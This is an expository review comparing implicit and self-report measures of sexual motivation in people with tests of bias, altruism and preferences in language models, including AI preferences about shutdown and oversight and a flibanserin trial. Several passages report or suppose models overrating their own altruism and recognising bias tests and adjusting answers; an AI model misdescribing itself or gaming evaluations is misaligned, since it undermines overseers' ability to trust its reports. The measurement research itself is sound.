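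Agreement is worse on sensitive social topics. Apsel and Jones report that correlations between implicit and self-reported bias are consistently weak. Measurement noise could explain some of this. *Sexual Motivation (Desire)* describes the reliability of the sexual versions of the implicit tests as satisfactory, without giving a figure. But the flanker score, like the scores on these tests, is a difference between reaction times, and it was poor at ranking people.

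Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. The traditional view is that it reveals attitudes that people can't or won't admit. Apsel and Jones describe another view, which has gained support in the last decade, that the scores reflect what people have often seen and heard together. Someone who has read many news stories linking a group to crime may pair the two quickly even if they think the link is nonsense.

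### Looking longer, and working to look longer

In a viewing-time test, people go through pictures at their own speed while a computer records how long they spend on each. They may think the researcher only wants their ratings of the pictures. Viewing times distinguish homosexual from heterosexual adults, and they correlate with how appealing people say they find the same material. Viewing times for films also correlate with those for still pictures, which is a rough indication of reliability.

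*Men on the "Pull"* (2009), an experiment with 29 heterosexual men, suggests that implicit tests and self-reports predict different things. The men pushed or pulled a joystick in response to sexual pictures. Their automatic tendency to approach the pictures mainly predicted how long they later looked at erotic slides. What they said about such material mainly predicted whether they chose an erotic calendar or an art calendar, which makes sense because answering questions and choosing a calendar are both deliberate. But with 29 men, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so chance could easily explain why one measure predicted a behavior and the other didn't.

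The key-press task makes people work a little to look at a picture for longer. In *Sex ratio influences the motivational salience of facial attractiveness*, each picture of a face stayed on the screen for four seconds unless the participant pressed certain keys. Each press on one pair of keys added a tenth of a second, and each press on another pair removed a tenth, so two extra seconds took 20 presses. The researchers told participants that the whole task would last three minutes, which implied that extra time on one picture would leave less for the others. *Predicting the reward value of faces and bodies from social perception* describes scores on this task as a good predictor of how strongly the brain responds to such pictures as rewards.

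*Hot or Not* used a version with sexual images in which the number of presses needed to see an image kept rising. In an earlier task, people had to hold back a response to some sexual images. This made them rate such images as less appealing, and in the second experiment, which tested only men, it also reduced the effort they would make to see them. Ratings and effort changed in the same direction, which is a better result for self-reports than most in this field.

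### Stories about a zipper

Schultheiss, Hinzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Causally Valid Picture-Story Measure of Sexual Motivation*, tested a way to measure sexual motivation without asking people about their own desires. People look at ambiguous pictures, such as one of a man standing behind a woman and holding the zipper of her dress, and write a story about each. Trained coders then count sexual themes, such as a character wanting sex, trying to get it, running into an obstacle or enjoying it. The idea is that people with stronger sexual motivation include more of these themes, without realising that the themes are being counted.

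*Sexual Motivation (Desire)* reports two experiments, with 154 and 171 people, in which erotic film clips increased the number of sexual themes, while neutral and unpleasant material did not. The increase went along with higher reported arousal. The score therefore responds to a change in sexual motivation, but this doesn't show whether it ranks people correctly, which was also a separate question for the flanker task.

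*Development and validation of a measure of sexual motivation* (2022), the project's final report to the German research funder DFG, found agreement between coders above 0.85 and a small to medium correlation with self-reported desire. People with higher scores also had sex with others more often. The agreement between coders shows that two readers find the same amount of sex in the same story, but the writer might produce a very different story a week later. Ågmo says that picture-story tests in general are reliable but that nobody has reliability figures for the sexual one. The link with partnered sex is encouraging but hard to interpret, because partnered sex also depends on having a willing partner.

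The project also used the key-press task as a check. According to Ågmo, people who had just seen sexual material kept erotic pictures on the screen for longer and neutral ones for less time. The DFG report adds that changes in the stories statistically explained part of this shift. One would expect this result if the stories measure motivation, but also if the film made people think about sex and those thoughts then influenced both their stories and what they chose to look at.

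### Whether men and women differ

Men report more sexual motivation than women, but Touraille and Ågmo found no difference between them in any of the implicit studies they reviewed. Men and women wrote equally sexual stories after watching an erotic film. They also scored the same on a variant of the Implicit Association Test, and on a test in which they briefly saw a picture of a couple having sex and then judged whether an unfamiliar Chinese character looked pleasant. In another experiment, people saw either a nude or a neutral picture for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and later chose a pen or a condom as a thank-you gift. Seeing the nude made people more likely to choose the condom, and the effect was the same in both sexes.

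Touraille and Ågmo conclude that men and women have equally strong sexual motivation and that a difference appears only when people can adjust their answers. They may be right, but finding no difference is weak evidence when the tests are noisy. Suppose the true difference is 0.69 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis of self-reports, and an implicit test has a reliability of 0.4. Noise widens the spread of scores, so the observed difference shrinks to 0.69 × √0.4, or 0.44. A study would need about 80 men and 80 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is roughly the total size of each film-clip experiment.

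Some of these tests may also measure the wrong thing, because a man and a woman who find pictures of sex equally pleasant can still differ in how often they want sex. Some of the difference between men and women in solitary sexual behaviour remained even with the fake lie detector.

### What replaces reaction time in a model

The time a language model takes to produce a word depends mainly on the model's size and the hardware, so it is not a useful measure of how closely the model associates two ideas. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes several substitutes for response time. Older tests use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, and calculate how close "engineer" is to "man" and to "woman". Others give the model a sentence with a gap, such as "[blank] likes math", and record how often or with what probability it fills the gap with "men".

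The most influential test, by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, needs only a prompt. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has to write "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is

bias = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that always reverses it scores −1. If a model assigns three of the seven career words to Ben and five of the seven family words to Julia, its score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.14.

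According to Apsel and Jones, Bai, Wang and colleagues tested models that had shown little bias when questioned directly. On the word test, the models showed significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They also showed social biases when they had to choose people for jobs or other roles.

It is less clear how well the word test predicts such decisions. Lin and Li say that prompt-based tests predict what models do in particular tasks better than embeddings do, but a test could outperform embeddings and still predict poorly. Apsel and Jones list the link between these scores and real-world outcomes as a question for further research.

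The test is probably not implicit in either of the two senses. A model can divide the words evenly if it chooses, and one that can recognise a personality questionnaire from five statements may well recognise that a list of careers followed by "Ben or Julia" is a test. *The Personality Illusion* used a similar word-matching task as its measure of biased behaviour, which it tried to predict from questionnaires. The results still matter because they reveal a pattern that direct questions miss. But a model could also treat the prompt as a word game and give the stereotypical answer because it is the obvious one.

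### Stated and associative bias in the same models

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit bias more directly in six models. To test associations, they gave a model ten shuffled names, five from each of two groups, and had it choose two to complete a sentence that linked one name with, for example, career and the other with family. They then put the group names into the sentence and asked the model to rate its agreement on a five-point scale. The models rarely agreed with the stereotyped sentences, though they often chose names that fit the stereotypes.

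Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model with no stereotypes could answer "neutral" every time and score zero on the rating scale, but the sentence task has no neutral option. If the model picked two of the ten names at random, it would produce the stereotype 28% of the time (1/2 × 5/9). If it always took one name from each group, it would do so 50% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama models and found a pattern that the baseline doesn't explain. Stated bias fell with more training data and larger models, but associative bias rose. Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models behave acceptably, greatly reduced stated bias but left associative bias roughly unchanged. One plausible reason is that larger models learn the patterns in human text, including stereotypes, more thoroughly, while alignment training mostly teaches them which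 opinions not to express.

### What happens when models reason first

If a model's word associations resemble human gut reactions, the model should be able to correct them by reasoning before it answers. Apsel and Jones tested this with the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, running the test for each one 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
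|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed more than two thirds of the measured bias in the GPT and Claude families and almost none in the other two. The Claude comparison is the best evidence of reasoning's effect, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two different models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they only told it to think step by step.

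To test whether reasoning weakens all associations, Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. "Cause" usually comes before something unpleasant, like damage, and "restore" before something pleasant, like peace. When asked, the models rated the two sets of words about equally, but they still tended to pair words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning doesn't disrupt associations in general, but helps some models apply values they learned in training, which include avoiding stereotypes but don't cover words like "cause".

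This explanation is attractive, but it depends on a single set of non-social words. Reasoning also had no significant effect on five of the 15 stereotypes, including those about skin tone and weight, so the lack of an effect on one more list is not very surprising. The researchers did not analyse what the models wrote while reasoning. A model may have identified the task as a bias test and adjusted its answers. In that case, reasoning would have lowered the score by revealing the test's purpose, but it might not change whom the model chooses to hire.

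### Hiding the purpose in an ordinary errand

Giving a model a task may be a better way to hide the purpose of a test from it. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 small tasks to six models and 100 Americans. The tasks never mentioned values but involved choices that could reflect them. For example, someone working out a restaurant bill has to decide how much to tip, and someone buying a fruit basket can pay more at a farmers' market or less at a chain store.

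About three quarters of the people paid 11% extra for the farmers' market, while most of the models rarely did. GPT-3.5 often tipped less than 10%, compared with nearly 20% for Gemini and the human participants. In 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. An assistant might make choices like these for someone. But the researchers compared the models only with people and with one another, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model that leaves small tips would have described itself as generous.

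### Three measures of altruism in 24 models

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared an association test, a self-report and a set of choices, as sex researchers do with people. He tested 24 models from nine companies, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

For the association test, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". A model scores 1 if it puts every kind word under "other-interest" and every unkind word under "self-interest". The scoring is similar to that of Bai, Wang and colleagues.

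For the choices, the model advised a friend in 17 situations and had to answer "A" or "B". In one situation, the friend could keep $100 or donate all of it; in another, relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move; in another, wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger. Andric had removed a third, balanced option because every model chose it every time in a pilot study. He ran each situation three times and calculated the share of answers that put other people first.

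For the self-report, the model rated 15 statements about itself from 1 to 7, such as that it usually encourages users to do small favours. Andric converted the average rating to a percentage:

self-rating = (average − 1) ÷ 6

The average across models was 5.65, which becomes 77.5%.

| | Average | Range across models | Correlation with choices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.87 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.22 (−0.19 to 0.57) |
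| Self-rating | 77.5% | 45.2% to 92.2% | 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.66) |
| Altruistic choices | 65.6% | 47.9% to 85.4% | |

Neither correlation with choices was statistically significant, nor was the correlation of 0.34 between associations and self-ratings. Self-ratings were on average 11.9 points higher than the share of altruistic choices, with an interval from 7.1 to 16.7. The gap was more than five points in 18 of the 24 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and 56% altruistic choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made altruistic choices 85% of the time, slightly above its self-rating of 81%. Andric concludes that associations don't predict behaviour and that models systematically overestimate their own altruism.

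The correlations don't support a firm conclusion in either direction. Andric calculates that with 24 models he had a 71% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50. By the same method, he had about a 41% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, and would have needed nearly 60 models for an 80% chance. Removing a single model can also change the results considerably. Recalculated from Andric's published scores, the correlation between self-rating and choices falls to about 0.24 without gpt-oss-120b and rises to about 0.44 without Grok 4 Fast. In his pilot with eight models, the correlation between associations and choices was −0.63, the opposite sign from the full study.

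The choice scores are rough too. If a model's choice changes in one of the 17 situations, its score moves by six points, and the standard deviation across models is only about nine.

A more basic problem with the association test is that it is close to a vocabulary test. "Selfish", "self-centered" and "self-serving" belong with "self-interest" because of what they mean, and a greedy person would sort them the same way. This is why ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. Andric acknowledges that the scores measure explicit associations between meanings rather than unconscious attitudes, although he keeps the name of the human test.

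The models also gave nothing up. Andric had them advise a friend because this made them hedge less, but telling someone else to donate $100 is not generosity. In one respect, asking for advice makes the comparison fairer than he suggests, because many of the self-report statements are also about what the model tells users. But those statements mostly describe moderate behaviour, like encouraging small favours and suggesting cooperative solutions, while the choices are all or nothing. So a model can truthfully say that it encourages people to help others and still tell a friend not to swim out to a drowning stranger.

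For the same reason, the 12-point gap does not strictly show overconfidence. An average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 can be rescaled to 77.5%, but it does not predict that the model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. If Andric had replaced the drowning stranger with someone who needs a door held open, the share of altruistic choices would probably have risen and the gap shrunk, without any change in the models or their self-ratings. Because the two percentages measure different things, only the models' ranks on each can be compared, and 24 models are too few for that.

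Andric recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behaviour in the area being tested. For example, a model could predict in how many of the 17 situations it will put other people first. A 12-point gap between that prediction and its choices would then be a real error.

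## How much a measured preference depends on the test

Two questionnaires about the same thing rarely give exactly the same results, so when a questionnaire's results don't match behaviour, the choice of questionnaire may explain some of the mismatch. Researchers can check this by comparing two ways of asking before they compare either with behaviour.

Questionnaires about sexual desire agree closely with each other. According to *Reliability and validity of the elements of desire questionnaire in premenopausal women*, scores on a new questionnaire correlated with the desire score of the Female Sexual Function Index at 0.79, and at 0.87 three months later, among women with low desire. *Construct validity of the PROMIS® sexual function and satisfaction measures* reports a correlation of 0.82 between two measures of sexual interest in men with cancer. Women's average concordance is only 0.26.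 The comparison is rough, because questionnaires cover weeks and concordance depends on the films and on when people give their ratings. But women's reports clearly agree less with their genital responses than two reports agree with each other.

Language models, by contrast, can score very differently on two tests of the same behaviour. Contreras wrote 240 statements for models to rate and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses, covering the same 12 kinds of behaviour. When he repeated the statements, the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or higher. But the order of the 25 models on the statements was almost unrelated to their order on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07, no better than the 0.09 he found between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour. There were only five scenarios for each kind of behaviour, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still,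 anyone who claims that these models misdescribe themselves has to specify whether they are testing the statement ratings or the scenario responses.

### Dividing up the variation

A correlation compares two measures at a time. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, analyses several influences on a score at once. A researcher asks every model about every outcome several times with each instrument, then works out how much of the variation in scores comes from each influence and each combination of influences.

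Suppose two models score free time and human oversight on two tests. The table shows how much higher each model scores free time than oversight on each test.

| | Forced choice | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| First case, model A | 2 | 2 |
| First case, model B | −2 | −2 |
| Second case, model A | 2 | −2 |
| Second case, model B | −2 | 2 |

In the first case, model A prefers free time and model B prefers oversight on every instrument. This variation comes from the combination of model and outcome. In the second case, the models differ just as much, but the difference reverses when the instrument changes, so the variation comes from the combination of model, outcome and instrument. A researcher who used only forced choice would get identical results in both cases.

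The generalisability coefficient is like a reliability, except that it also counts a change of instrument as error:

generalisability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ instruments + R ÷ (instruments × repeats))

M is the variance from model and outcome, T is the variance from all three together, and R is the variance between repeats of the same question. Extra repeats shrink only the last term.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented data on language models grading students' writing. Each combination of model and prompt gave nearly the same grades when repeated, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94. When variation from the choice of model and prompt counted as error, the coefficient for a single rating was 0.74. Repeating that rating five times raised the coefficient only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

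### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences in large models, while Mikaelson and colleagues found few coherent trade-offs. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which of these explained the different findings. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the test.

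The 15 outcomes all concerned AI systems themselves, such as shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung put them to eight models with five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- a points game with outcomes graded by number, from Mikaelson and colleagues
- a similar game with outcomes graded in words, after Keeling and colleagues
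- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a question about which of two outcomes the model is about to choose

Five repeats gave 11,400 scored answers in all. The main analysis covers five models, because three others gave too many unusable answers. Hung had to standardise the scores because a switching point in a game and an exchange rate are measured on different scales.

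| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Only the third and fourth rows describe how preferences differ between models. The share of the variance in those two rows that depends on the instrument is 0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%. Limited data would produce some apparent dependence even if the instruments agreed, so Hung simulated 200 studies with no instrument effect. In those simulations, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

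The same figures show how well a model's preferences carry over to new instruments, with five repeats each time:

- five instruments: 0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 ÷ 5 + 0.3279 ÷ 25) = 0.348
- one instrument: 0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279 ÷ 5) = 0.096
- 38 instruments: 0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 ÷ 38 + 0.3279 ÷ 190) = 0.80

Researchers conventionally want a reliability of 0.80 for a decision about an individual case. With one instrument, repeating the test indefinitely would raise reliability to only 0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.12. Hung estimates 0.051 for the earlier single-instrument studies, assuming that they asked each question once. But Keeling and colleagues ran each version 50 times, which would give about 0.12. The figure of 38 instruments is a projection that assumes the other 33 would resemble the first five.

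Scores from similar instruments correlated strongly. Averaged over all eight models, the scores from forced choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and those from the numerical and verbal points games at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Since a prediction is a self-report, the models' reports matched their forced choices far better than those choices matched their behavior in the games. However, the prompts for predicting and choosing were so similar that Hung suggests counting them as one instrument.

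The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.89 for differences between models in their acceptance of human oversight, and above 0.70 for criticism and the properties of a successor model. It was zero for deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reduced computing power, memory, and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero would result if all five models had the same preference, so it doesn't show that they are indifferent to these outcomes.

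### How far to trust the 87.6%

The five models' average rankings of the outcomes were similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. This probably lowered the coefficient, just as similar scores lower the flanker task's reliability. But it can't explain why the average ranking from forced choice was unrelated to the one from the numerical game, because that comparison doesn't depend on differences between models.

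The exchange-rate question was a poor instrument. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero 96% of the time, so standardising its scores would mostly have magnified a few stray answers. However, the instrument's share stayed between 81% and 93% when Hung left out any one of the five instruments, so the exchange-rate question alone did not cause the result.

The 87.6% figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, so we can't tell from it whether their preferences would have been more stable. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the scored questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Hermes 3 often ran past the length limit, and only 37% of its answers were usable.

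Hung did the work for a research sprint. AI Safety South Africa's *Digital Minds Research Sprint*, the page for the event's Cape Town hub, describes a hackathon that runs from Friday evening to Sunday. Hung designed a behavioural task in which one option would carry a penalty or a reward, but never built it. The points games do penalise some answers, but only within a prompt about imagined outcomes. The study therefore compares only ways of asking, and can't show whether the results of a behavioural test would differ from the answers to the questions more than those answers differ from one another.

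### The same order at different exchange rates

Preferences look much steadier when the method of measuring them stays the same. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average.

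Measurements of a model's preferences agree partly because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to owing a dollar, and almost any method will put those in the same order. Showing women varied films similarly raises the concordance between their reported and genital arousal. The agreement was weaker for outcomes about human lives in different regions, where the correlation between each model's two least similar contexts averaged 0.71.

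The contexts also agreed less on the level of the exchange rates. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Changes of this size can reverse a ranking when two outcomes are close. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

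Answer format has a similar effect on how models rate tasks. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 12, which included writing a poem, designing a lethal virus and doing nothing. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. The models rated the same tasks above doing nothing in both formats, and the same tasks below it, but the sizes of the ratings often differed. Some of this came from refusals, since in free text both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks. For some tasks the difference was still too large to be chance. The models did not carry out the tasks they chose.

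Questions about money show the same weakness. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model says the user would pay at most $300 for one room and $220 for another, the second room should need to be $80 cheaper to be equally attractive. When the researchers asked for that difference directly, the answer was detectably different in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13%, the two methods clearly favoured opposite options. The researchers averaged 15 answers to each question, and more repeats would measure the mismatch more precisely without removing it. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the results show a problem with the method of measurement but not with a model's account of itself.

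*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an even clearer contradiction. When asked for the highest annual tax it would accept in various scenarios, a Claude Haiku model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. But when asked to vote on a tax of $3,000, it voted yes every time, even when its stated income was lower. When it could reason before naming a figure, its answers were 2.8 times as high.

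### Room for "equal" and "it depends"

Another drawback of forced choice is that it records indifference as a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects agreement between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and ranked 16 values by how often each won. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, such as one facing an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Each dilemma offered two actions, and choosing one counted as a win for the values it supported and a loss for those the other supported. As in the study by Gu and colleagues, these "revealed" preferences are still choices between written options.

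The researchers then changed which answers they allowed:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; for Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

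Models may answer almost at random when they have no clear priority, which would explain the second row. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so allowing them removed the weakest comparisons and kept only those in which a model chose an option. When neutral answers were allowed, more capable models also tended to show closer agreement.

The third row doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values. Many of them answered "equal" or "depends" to most of the dilemmas. "Depends" can be a sensible answer to a moral dilemma, but these neutral answers left few choices from which to rank the models' values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just under that limit would have picked a side in only about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. A ranking of 16 values based on 30 decisions is mostly noise.

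They also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas and telling it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This often lowered the agreement, which fell consistently in the Claude models but rose modestly in a few small models, such as Gemma 3 4B. The researchers suggest that a list of values can't easily override a model's existing habits and may interfere with them. The scoring may also contribute, because another language model decided which values each action supported, and a model that followed its ranking but interpreted a dilemma differently would lose points.

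A neutral option doesn't always matter this much. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding "Prefer not to answer" rarely moved models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

### Why a repeated answer can be stable when a reworded one is not

A model can answer consistently for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two by comparing statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite. On a scale from 1 to 5, the estimates for anxiety are

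trait = 3 + (average for anxious statements − average for calm statements) ÷ 2

bias = (average for anxious statements + average for calm statements) ÷ 2 − 3

A person who answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, which is average, and a bias of 1. Even if it gives the same two answers every time, it would look anxious on a questionnaire made up only of anxious statements and calm on one made up only of calm statements.

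This bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between 56 models on the Big Five traits, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Most of the models were open and had no more than 70 billion parameters, and the ten commercial ones were less biased. The bias probably doesn't explain the disagreement Contreras found, because he reversed about half of his statements.

Rewording a question does not always affect the answers this much. When Nahum and colleagues asked the same question about motivation twice, the ratings correlated at 0.88. Ratings from differently framed questions still correlated at 0.64 to 0.84, but all of those questions used similar rating scales and mentioned motivation explicitly.

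Measures that bypass a model's answers can also depend on the test. Researchers sometimes estimate evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity, by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), differences between models account for only a small share of the variation in these scores. Most of the rest comes from the interaction between model and prompt, so the ranking of the models changes with the prompt. Averaging over more prompts can correct this, but adding test items to the same prompt can't.

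## Which measure to believe when they disagree

A drug company has to choose the main outcome of a trial before it sees the results. If a drug makes women report more desire but leaves their genital response unchanged, whether it counts as effective depends on which outcome the company chose. People who test language models face a similar choice when a model's reported preferences don't match its behavior. Some researchers trust the response that people can't control, some trust the person's own account, and others think the two measure different things.

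### The case for automatic responses

In *Sexual Motivation (Desire)*, Ågmo argues that drug trials should stop relying on self-reports. His argument has four steps:

- Sexual motivation is activity in the brain, which he calls the sexual central motive state. This activity never becomes conscious, although some of its effects do.
- It increases genital blood flow automatically, so the size of the genital response shows how strong the motivation is.
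- People can adjust their reports to fit social expectations, and they can't report motivation they haven't noticed.
- Trials should therefore measure genital responses, and use implicit tests for the mental side of motivation.

There is good evidence that the genital response can be automatic. Ågmo describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed people a neutral image, too briefly for them to notice, just before a pornographic clip. Afterwards the image alone produced a genital response, although people still didn't notice seeing it.

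But an automatic response can still be a biased measure. Sweating is automatic, but people sweat from heat as well as fear. Genital responses also depend on more than sexual motivation, since disgust can weaken them and anxiety can strengthen them. Drugs can also affect them, and Ågmo notes that sildenafil acts directly on the erectile tissue. A trial that measured only genital response could therefore lead to its approval as a treatment for low desire even if women felt no more aroused.

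Ågmo also accepts that nobody can measure the central motive state itself. His second step requires genital responses to rise and fall with that state, so nobody can check this step directly.

### Women with low desire

Ågmo says that in the laboratory, the genital responses of women diagnosed with low desire are indistinguishable from those of healthy women. If genital response showed the strength of sexual motivation, one would expect these women to have weaker responses.

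In one of the studies he cites, *Genital arousal and responsive desire among women* (2024), Blumenstock, Suschinsky and colleagues showed a sexual film to 100 women, 27 of whom probably had a disorder of low interest or arousal. Unexpectedly, those 27 had stronger genital responses than the others, by about half a standard deviation, though the result was only just statistically significant.

Other results depend on how researchers summarise the recording, even when volunteers can't edit the response. Handy, Stanton and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in Perceived and Physiologic Genital Arousal*, combined data on 214 women, including 40 with arousal problems and 102 with no sexual difficulties. The groups did not differ in their average response, highest response or percentage change. When the researchers analysed the whole recording over time, the women with arousal problems started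 lower, rose faster and reached a similar level. The lower start is hard to interpret, because millivolts are not comparable between women.

Earlier evidence was mixed too. Meston, Rellini and McCall (2010) describe some studies that found weaker responses in women with arousal and orgasm difficulties and one that found no difference. In one study, women's genital responses did not change significantly after sex therapy.

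Ågmo offers two explanations for the normal responses. The problem may be limited to a particular partner or situation, which a film in a laboratory would not reveal. Or the motivation may be present but kept out of consciousness, an idea he takes from Freud.

Both explanations weaken the case for judging treatments by genital response. If a woman has lost interest in her partner, her response to a film of strangers is largely irrelevant. If she is motivated but doesn't feel it, her genital response is already normal, and the treatment has to change what she feels. Ågmo suggests that a drug could strengthen the motivation until she becomes aware of it. Her genital response might then rise as well, but researchers would have to ask her whether she felt desire.

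Ågmo's best evidence comes from a small experiment. *Induction of sexual arousal in women* (Bloemers, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2010) recorded the responses of eight women with low desire and eight healthy women to erotic clips, once in a laboratory and once at home. The women with low desire responded about equally in both places. The difference between the groups arose because the healthy women responded more at home. Ågmo wrongly says that the response of the women with low desire was much reduced at home.

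If larger studies confirm this, home recordings could detect a problem that laboratory recordings miss. But with eight women in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Finding no difference in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The healthy women also felt more at ease and less inhibited at home, while the women with low desire did not, so the recordings may have reflected how comfortable the women were. Ågmo calls his conclusions from the experiment preliminary because nobody has repeated it.

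The two measures he recommends can also disagree. In the sorting test by Brauer and colleagues, women with low desire differed from other women, although such women often have normal genital responses. A trial that used both measures would still need a rule for which one to believe.

### The case for the patient's own account

A woman who seeks treatment for low desire is unhappy that she no longer feels it. The current American label for flibanserin (Sprout Pharmaceuticals, 2025) describes the condition as low sexual desire that causes marked distress or interpersonal difficulty. *Current Regulatory Framework* (Whitaker, 2014) gives the official psychiatric criteria, which require distress and at least three of six symptoms, such as fewer erotic thoughts and less pleasure during sex. Doctors learn about the distress and the symptoms mainly by asking the patient.

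On this view, a treatment that increases blood flow but leaves the woman just as unhappy about her desire has failed. Ågmo himself uses the distress requirement to object to animal research, arguing that a female rat that spends little time with males doesn't necessarily have a sexual disorder, because nobody knows whether this distresses her. Genital recordings don't show whether a woman is distressed either.

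Ågmo objects that questionnaires ignore unconscious motivation and so might miss even a strong drug effect. But if a woman never notices the effect, it would not relieve a complaint about what she feels.

His concern about edited answers also matters less in a randomised trial than in a comparison of men and women. Suppose the true average desire is 4 with the drug and 3 with a placebo, and embarrassment leads women in both groups to report one point too little. The reported averages are then 3 and 2, but the difference is still 1. Editing distorts the result only if it differs between the groups. This could happen if women taking the drug recognise it from its side effects and then expect to feel better.

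Ågmo's criticism of relying on people's memory is stronger. He cites studies in which people's diaries of exercise and sleep differed substantially from objective records. In one flibanserin trial, women could fill in their diary up to seven days late, and the published report doesn't give the number who did so.

### One drug, several outcomes

Researchers who trust what a patient reports still have to decide what to ask her. Sprout Pharmaceuticals and CenterWatch's *Addyi flibanserin* describes the different ways in which the three main trials of flibanserin in premenopausal women measured its benefit.

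| Outcome | What the women recorded | Flibanserin compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying sexual events | The number per month | Larger increase in all three trials |
| Daily desire | The strongest desire of each day, from 0 to 3, added up over 28 days | No significant difference in the first two trials |
| Remembered desire | How often they felt desire over four weeks, and how strongly, scored from 1.2 to 6 | Larger increase in the third trial |

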